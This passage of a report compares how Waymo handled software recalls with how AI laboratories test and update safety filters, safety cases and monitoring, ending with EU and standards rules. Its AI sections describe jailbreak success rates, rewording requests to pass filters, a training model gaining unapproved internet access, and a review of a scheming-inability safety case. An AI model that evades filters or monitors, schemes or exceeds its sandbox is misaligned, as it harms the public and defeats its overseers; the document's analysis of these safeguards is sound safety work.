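Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month, after a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known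 event. The company knows of 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

A small trial release would probably not have caught the fault in time. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November come to about one every 1.2 million miles. A trial on 5 percent of the fleet would cover 100,000 miles a week and take about 12 weeks, on average, to produce its first citation. Citations undercount the events, since the first event led to no citation, but a staged test with a parked school bus would still take far less driving.

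Waymo could also have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD). A letter had cited 19 violations in Austin and asked the company to stop operating at certain times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service in school districts. The company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

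### Whether the school-bus fix worked

At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, a person who advises the software: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

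The November fix may have worked as designed that morning. It stopped the software from putting priority vehicles ahead of the duty to wait, but the wrong answer came from a person. If a team tests only whether it has removed one cause, the test can succeed while cars still pass school buses. The acceptance criterion should therefore cover the hazard itself, whether the error comes from the software or from a person advising the car.

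On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) states that most of the incidents it identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The query is meant to assess whether the fix was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents, and is not a finding against Waymo.

NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix is hard to interpret without more figures. The first known incident happened eight weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after. If NHTSA counted incidents for that whole period and they had continued at a constant weekly rate, about 86 percent would have come after the fix. A share of 55 percent would therefore mean a large improvement, and 90 percent would mean none. School holidays and the growth of the fleet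 also complicate the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public.

Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

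The remedy date is only the day the last vehicle received the software, and showing that the fix worked takes longer. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive about 36 million miles without a citation to show with 95 percent confidence that the citation rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. At two million miles a week, that would take 18 weeks, excluding school holidays. Waymo reports that it successfully validated the fix before release, but its filing gives no criteria or results.

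### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. The weak point was the response, because Waymo had not designed the software to stop the car in every such case on faster roads. A novelty detector would have added little, since the software had already detected the water.

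Waymo restricted its service the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it describes the change as a narrower "approved scope of operation", meaning a narrower ODD. Weather controls and new maps kept the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

The restriction makes such encounters less likely but does not change how the car responds to deep water. It also depends on a forecast, and a blocked drain can flood a road when no flooding is forecast. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, therefore recorded the change as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing a permanent remedy.

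### Freeway construction, April to June 2026

Waymo took several attempts to fix the freeway problem. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April it happened five more times. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had put in place measures that improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

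In the Phoenix incidents, the closures were planned and had signs at the ramps, whereas in the Bay Area incidents the cars were already on the freeway and had to recognise a row of cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Measures designed around the April events might not have helped with either fault.

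Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car in a construction zone, so the remedy depends partly on their accuracy. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, but NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dated 17 June, still listed the remedy as under development.

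Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, 37 days after the restriction, and all driverless vehicles had the software by 29 June. Waymo does not say whether every car that used a freeway in those four days already had the software.

### The freeway ban and the November recalls

After the June software update, Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the recall notice that the company made a change on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that within days three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. Rivers dates these entries to 9 November. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars did so on Route 101 on 5 November, which would have been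 before the change. The recall documents are probably more reliable on the timing, since Waymo has the vehicles' logs.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The department also cited a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The ban applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo cannot test a new version on those freeways without a driver. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems.

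Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, and filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November without a permanent remedy. A complete freeway ban is much easier to carry out than avoiding only closed lanes, because a map shows which roads are freeways. Avoiding only closed lanes requires someone to know about each closure or the car to recognise it, and Waymo imposed the limit because its cars had failed to recognise closures. Under the ban, Waymo loses all its freeway trips and may move some driving to streets with more pedestrians. None of the recall reports from earlier in the year includes an estimate of that risk.

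The second November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Reuters report *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. In such a case, the correct response can depend on a signal that the sensors no longer detect. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

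### Waymo's safety record

Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology. It reports no collisions from the school-bus fault and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November. It also says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The fair comparison for a driverless car is with real drivers, and the five who passed the bus in Austin show that human drivers also break the rule against passing school buses. Before it decided on the December recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people do this.

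A low crash rate does not rule out a serious fault in rare situations, such as driving through construction zones or near stopped school buses. Similarly, model A's average over all weather did not show its errors in fog.

Cars in a fleet also share defects in a way that individual drivers do not. Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the vehicles in its school-bus, flood and June freeway recalls had the defect, and seven of those vehicles entered closed lanes on one day in May. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next car with the same software is likely to misread it too. The risk to a road crew therefore depends on how rare the mistake is and how quickly Waymo can stop the other cars after it first happens.

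On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, which does not concern a fault for which Waymo has issued a recall.

### What the filings leave out

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its recall reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction, so readers have to look for the cause in the other fields. Waymo does not say there whether a learned component was responsible. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users, which developers often do with learned models. But the fault also required the older feature, which could have been a rule that a programmer wrote. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" suggests a perception error,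 while the wrong priority between hazards could come from either learned or hand-written software.

The dates help distinguish regressions from older faults. For school buses, Waymo limits the defect to releases from one 11-week period. For flooded roads and freeway construction, it lists systems going back to March 2022, which suggests that no recent update introduced those faults. Rolling back to a release from before the 11-week period could have fixed the school-bus problem, though it would also have removed later improvements. It would not have helped with the other two.

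The reports also omit how many school buses and construction zones the cars handled correctly. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate before and after a fix. Waymo does not publish the test results behind its decision to return to freeways in June, or a condition that would have required it to leave them again. NHTSA may know more than it has published, since it sent Waymo a formal request for information about school buses on 3 December 2025.

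## Safety filters and safety cases at AI laboratories

Like Waymo, an AI laboratory that serves a language model over the internet can update every copy of its product at once. The product's safety also depends partly on a learned component, a filter that estimates whether a request or an answer is dangerous. Usually one filter checks what the user writes and another checks what the model produces. The system refuses a request that the first filter rates too dangerous, and it can stop an answer partway if the second filter detects danger.

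*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for language models, describes how the largest laboratories screen their traffic. Anthropic starts with a written "constitution" of what its model Claude may and may not help with, generates synthetic examples from it and trains the filters on those. The factory vehicle's developers had no such document. But Anthropic's filters still learn only from the examples, so a subject that the constitution omits will probably be missing from the training data too.

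OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is slower because it reasons about a case before deciding. Smaller classifiers select the cases it assesses, and to avoid delays it sometimes runs while the conversation continues. It may then reach its verdict after the user has read the answer, which is too late to withhold the text, though OpenAI can still act against the account.

### Which changes a filter has to withstand

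The shifts that a filter's developers have to consider resemble those in the factory, except for the last:

| Change | Example | What it does to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | An outbreak makes many people ask about a virus | Input shift: more harmless questions look like dangerous ones |
| Languages | The product launches in a country whose language is rare in the training data | Input shift: errors may rise in that language only |
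| Users | The laboratory gives vetted biologists wider access | Concept shift: the same question now has a different right answer |
| Products | The model starts to read long files or operate other software | Input shift: the danger may lie in an action instead of a sentence |
| Deliberate misuse | Someone rewords a request until it passes | No stable distribution, so the developers need a threat model |

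The third row already applies at OpenAI, which offers stronger cybersecurity and biology capabilities only to specialists it has vetted. A filter that processes only the text cannot distinguish these specialists from other users, so the system also has to check who is asking. Companies that build products on a laboratory's model add further variation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that classifiers may also be relevant to these companies, which often know their users better than the laboratory does.

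Ten topics, 20 languages and five products make 1,000 slices. By the rule of three, showing that the filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests in every slice would require it to catch all of 3,000 independent cases per slice, or three million in total. Synthetic text is much cheaper than photographs of fog, but translating one request into 20 languages does not produce 20 independent cases.

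### A new model behind the same filter

A filter's environment also includes the model it protects, which the laboratory replaces every few months. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage when asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent of the toxins and 6.6 percent of the harmless sequences. The models differ in size as well as age, so a new release may not change refusal rates this much.

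Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of dangerous requests. A model that refuses nothing would answer all the requests the filter missed, but if the model refused 83 percent of dangerous requests independently of the filter, fewer than 1 percent of all dangerous requests would get an answer. A laboratory that measured only the second combination could replace the model with one that refuses less, keep the same filter, and end up with a system that answers several times as many dangerous requests. The estimate of less than 1 percent is also optimistic, because the model may misclassify the same requests as harmless that the filter does.

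A more capable model can make each miss more harmful even if the miss rate stays the same. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. In the yard record's terms, a new capability level is a trigger, and the old acceptance criterion no longer applies.

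### What filters catch, refuse and cost

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. According to *Exstill*, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. Refusals on live Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing. More recent figures are about 1 percent extra computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

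The 4.4 percent is a rate per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. They are not, and a laboratory can notice a user who keeps trying, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Tests with synthetic jailbreaks also may not predict how a filter performs against real attackers, just as tests in artificial fog may not predict performance in real fog.

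A filter that mistakenly refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries refuses one in 2,000 overall, but the rate can be much higher for some subjects. If biology made up 1 percent of harmless queries and accounted for all the mistaken refusals, the filter would refuse one harmless biology query in 20. Most refusals could also be mistaken, as with the novelty detector's alarms. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous and the filter caught 95 percent of those, about 98 percent of all refusals would be mistaken.

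The amount of extra computation that filters need depends on the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based its estimate on the average length of requests and answers in 1,000 random Claude.ai exchanges, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The input filter reads the whole request and writes one token. The output filter reads the answer and writes none, because it produces a score directly. A filter that writes out its reasoning needs more computation, by an amount that varies from case to case. The overhead is the ratio of the filters' computation to that of the model they protect, so the same filter has a lower overhead with a larger model. The estimate goes out of date if users start to send longer files.

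Most of the later savings in computing come from screening in stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computing rejected most of the irrelevant cases and left those that needed more to later layers. In a language model, the first layer can be a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the model already computes as it writes. If the probe passes 1 percent of exchanges to a second classifier, the second one uses a hundredth of the computing it would need to check them all. The probe can be oversensitive, because its false alarms use some extra computing but do not by themselves cause a refusal. However, anything the probe misses never reaches the second classifier.

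*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests such a combination on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The combination resisted attacks better than the small second classifier did alone, with a hundredth of the computation. Because any filter can catch more by refusing more, the researchers made the comparison fair by setting every system to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. The refusal rate could differ in a product whose users differ from WildChat's.

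OpenAI uses far more computing to monitor its models' tool use during training. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. This takes more work than judging one answer, so the 20 percent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1 percent.

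### Retesting and updating a filter

Anthropic's developers can add a topic by extending the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. In the 2026 system, a classifier built from a Claude Sonnet model gives each training exchange a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. A probe trained on these scores could reproduce the classifier's errors, so the developers need test cases that the classifier did not label.

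After a model update, a probe needs retraining and a new threshold, as the vehicle's novelty detector does. A filter that reads only text will still run, but it needs retesting on the new model's answers. Updating a filter to cover new topics also requires a regression test on harmless requests, because a filter trained to recognise a new weapon may start blocking questions about ordinary chemistry.

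OpenAI has its own staff use new models behind the same misuse classifiers that the public will get, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before it releases its most advanced models, automated attackers test the safeguards again, and the company reviews alerts from staff use for changes in behaviour. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse that the filters missed. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks a single exchange cannot do.

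### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company divided a model's life into research, staff use and release, and required a safety review before each move to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, because the safeguards differ between stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
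|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by the public and by companies | Training the model to behave as intended, classifiers and later investigation |

Before giving staff access to a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. OpenAI also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would act, much as AMLAS suggests running a new system in shadow mode. Outside organisations test its most capable models before release. If the evidence is inadequate, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

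The review before staff use matches advice in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, had been looser, covering internal use only where a model might get around oversight.

OpenAI is less firmly committed to safety cases than to these reviews. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.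 A document can satisfy them without being the kind of complete argument that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for.

Some of the rules already have the form of a monitor's specification. Under the August rules, if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, as 日本時事新聞 reports. If the alert belonged to the highest class, the response missed its deadline by about two hours. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control fails, frontier research models stop too, just as the factory vehicle waits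 when its visibility sensor gives no reading.

External organisations have begun to check these systems from within OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These rules cover part of what Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to disclose.

### The external review of a Google DeepMind safety case

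In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Stephen Barrett and five colleagues reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (27 April 2026). The reviewers included Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of *Assurance 2.0*, and they used its method.

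The reviewers could not tell exactly which system the case covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind did not state how many copies would run or what would happen after an update. It limited the claim to "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. A fault in a model that helps maintain Android could affect billions of people, so a claim covering all of Google would need more evidence.

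DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues call this boundary informal because DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable. A time limit is particularly weak here because the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, and developers work to improve some of those abilities to make the product more useful.

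The reviewers want limits stated for each model version, deployment context and level of capability. Their triggers for reassessment include model updates, sudden gains in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. They also want near misses and odd behaviour during deployment to be used to update the list of hazards.

Measured against other safety-critical industries, the published case lacked several standard items:

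- a hazard log, with causes, consequences and severity, from a recognised method of analysis
- a numerical target for reducing risk, and a rating of how critical the system is
- a link from each safety requirement to the test that supports it, with the confidence required
- a description of the controls that limit faults while the model runs
- an estimate of the risk that remains

DeepMind described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions), which the reviewers considered a useful start. The other documents may exist but be unpublished. DeepMind may also have intended the case as research, whereas the reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. The reviewers add that the gaps reflect the state of the field. A laboratory can readily close some of them by listing a model's version, its tools and the teams that have access to it, but nobody has a sound way to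 calculate the probability that a model will scheme.

### How far practice from vehicles and medicine carries over

Version-linked records, staged release and written triggers need little adaptation for AI laboratories. Laboratories have one advantage over Waymo or a hospital because they handle more cases. A laboratory needs about 20,000 harmless requests to have a good chance of noticing that mistaken refusals have doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, and staff have to read only the requests the filter refused. Dangerous requests that the filter misses are harder to count, because people who get dangerous help do not report it.

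Statistical evidence about misses carries over less well, because an error rate measured on random cases does not show how often a filter will miss the cases attackers choose. Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of dangerous requests. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25 percent, but an attacker looks for the requests that both miss. Extra layers still help, but a laboratory cannot simply multiply their error rates in its safety case. The safety case has to state what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker can make and how soon the laboratory would respond. The supporting evidence comes from people who are trying to defeat the system, and it goes out of date as attackers learn from one another, even if the laboratory changes nothing.

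The other difficulty is that reviews are slow. The DeepMind review took six people one day a week for three months, and it appeared almost a year after the safety case, which was meant to last about four months. Laboratories cannot wait that long for each version. Under a plan modelled on the PCCP, reviewers could approve the tests, limits and triggers once, and the laboratory could then apply them to every release. Such a plan would cover retraining a filter to handle another language, but not a model like Astra, because a PCCP covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance, and a new level of capability calls for a new safety case.

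## What laws and standards require

No law requires an AI laboratory to adopt a change plan like the PCCP, but makers of medical devices, machines and vehicles face binding rules on many of the same points. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though following one is often the easiest way to show that a product meets the law.

### Which European rules apply, and when

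The broadest of these laws is the AI Act of 2024, which the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists as in force. Its main safety duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These dates now hold:

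| System, if high-risk | Source of its AI safety requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a power or water supply | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software | The AI Act, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless factory vehicle | Machinery law, with new AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Vehicle and aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account | Depends on each sector's rules |

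The postponement does not cover the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed. In practice, the monitoring and reporting duties should therefore start on the same dates as the postponed rules.

The factory vehicle's developers will have to follow machinery law instead of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must add requirements on robustness, documentation, monitoring and incident reporting to machinery law that match those in the Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the Act.

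Since 2 December 2026, EU law has barred companies from releasing in the EU any AI system that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The EU lists refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. Companies must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including ways around the filter. Separate articles require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce wider risks.

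### Documenting the decision

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, a provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the training data and where they came from
- the test methods, the measures used, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
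- the system's known limits
- any changes the provider has planned in advance
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Most of the yard record would fit under these headings, but Annex IV does not require an expiry date or a list of triggers that oblige the team to reopen a decision.

The provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. For diagnostic software, the agreement could require a scanner's maker to announce changes in how the scanner processes images. The rule exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models.

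Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design, and outside assessors will have to accept it.

The Act requires documents that demonstrate compliance, but it does not require a safety case, which links claims, arguments and evidence. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, does require one. It lists subjects that the safety case must address and provides for independent assessment, but leaves the company to choose and justify its own acceptance criteria. Its main role is therefore to make gaps in the argument visible, not to certify that a vehicle is safer than some fixed level. The new United Nations rules may soon make a safety case compulsory for driverless cars in many countries.

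### Testing against stated conditions

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. The article lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It separately covers attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged.

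Article 9 also requires providers to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. For systems under the Act, the criterion must therefore be set before the test, as it was in the yard record, but the provider chooses the threshold.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a voluntary specification that offers more detail for road vehicles. It covers AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds, with a focus on machine learning. ISO, the international standards body, already lists it for revision.

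The British Standards Institution published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, one of the developers of AMLAS. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a camera system that detects stop signs. Each level of requirements leads to the next:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
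| Detector | Find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames; avoid false detections in more than 99 percent of frames; place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Robustness | The same score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Data | Samples for every realistic combination of these conditions |

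Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. A single score makes it easier to choose between models, but it can hide a trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Hawkins therefore requires the developers to justify why a score of 0.90 is enough to meet all three of the detector's requirements.

The data requirement is hard to meet. The example starts with about 52,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 of each kind, but the stated conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Even without the unrealistic combinations, a typical kind of sign would have few or no photographs for many of the rest. The developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The photographs come from Germany, so they also remove signs that are not used on British roads.

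People who had no part in development create the verification data. The data include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. One test adds artificial haze to images until the model's score falls below 0.90. The chosen model's score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

Someone would have to convert that setting into metres of visibility before it could become a limit in the ODD. In street scenes, artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, which is a reason to check the result with real photographs as well. The stated aim is to detect signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example includes no human score. Hawkins suggests that the developers could restrict the vehicle to lighter fog if the model does not work well enough in thick fog.

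Aviation does not yet have a comparable standard. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are jointly writing one, called ED-324 and ARP6983. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft of the standard, describes a cautious first edition. It would cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Aviation engineers grade software from A, the most serious, to E by the effects of a failure, and the draft allows machine learning only up to level C, for failures with "major" but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. The first edition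 leaves out information security and human factors. Companies will have to follow the published standard only if an aviation authority or a contract requires it.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on robustness. Their plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation, so assessors can examine it before the system is sold.

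The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for this plan. The European Union has replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can fit monitoring to their own organisation. A maker of diagnostic software and a water company, for example, need different signals. But regulators may find it harder to compare plans, because Article 72 does not specify how many cases a provider must label or how quickly it must respond to an alarm.

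According to its contents list, ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on operation that covers regular re-evaluation of the safety argument, field data, evaluation of new risks, and the retraining and reapproval of models. The stop-sign example in Hawkins ends with verification, so it has no monitors, alarm limits or updates, but it includes two requirements that prepare for them. Developers must identify safety requirements that support protective measures in operation, and their data management process must account for weaknesses found after deployment.

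One possible monitor for the stop-sign detector would compare the camera's detections with a map of known signs. It would count the mapped signs that the camera missed to estimate misses per 1,000 miles, the quantity in the vehicle-level requirement. It would not detect misses of new signs until someone added those signs to the map. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators. Each one tracks whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the yard, the share of operating time in fog is one such indicator.

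Britain is considering stricter monitoring for medical devices. Device makers there have had to run a surveillance system since June 2025, but an independent commission concluded that regulation still suits products that change little after approval. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published the commission's recommendations on 10 September 2026 in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). They include continuous monitoring in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026).

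HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health-technology news report, says the commission wants more regular reports on how AI devices perform, and contracts that state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls. The division matters because a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has changed its scanners or started treating different patients, and the hospital may be unable to measure the model's errors. In earlier research for the commission, 65 percent of respondents wanted more surveillance of devices after sale.

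The government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not make them law. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the MHRA will, as a first practical step, use the next phase of its AI Airlock, a programme that tests regulation on real products, to study the monitoring of products after sale.

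### Reporting incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, and must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. Installing a new model before then could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

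Under the AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as death, serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The incident in the yard would not qualify, because the person stepped aside unhurt. Under American vehicle law, by contrast, Waymo had to report its school-bus defect even though it knew of no collision. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on injuries.

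Reports of single incidents also miss gradual declines in performance. To address this gap, the British commission recommends a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks, according to HTN. The commission also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems with medicines and devices, and fining manufacturers that break the law.

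Such a process would need to define decline. Without a stated limit, a manufacturer could attribute a five-point drop in sensitivity to chance, and a small hospital might not have enough labelled cases to prove otherwise.

### Reassessing a system after a change

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

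Consider software that looks for lung disease in scans:

| Event | New assessment? |
|---|---|
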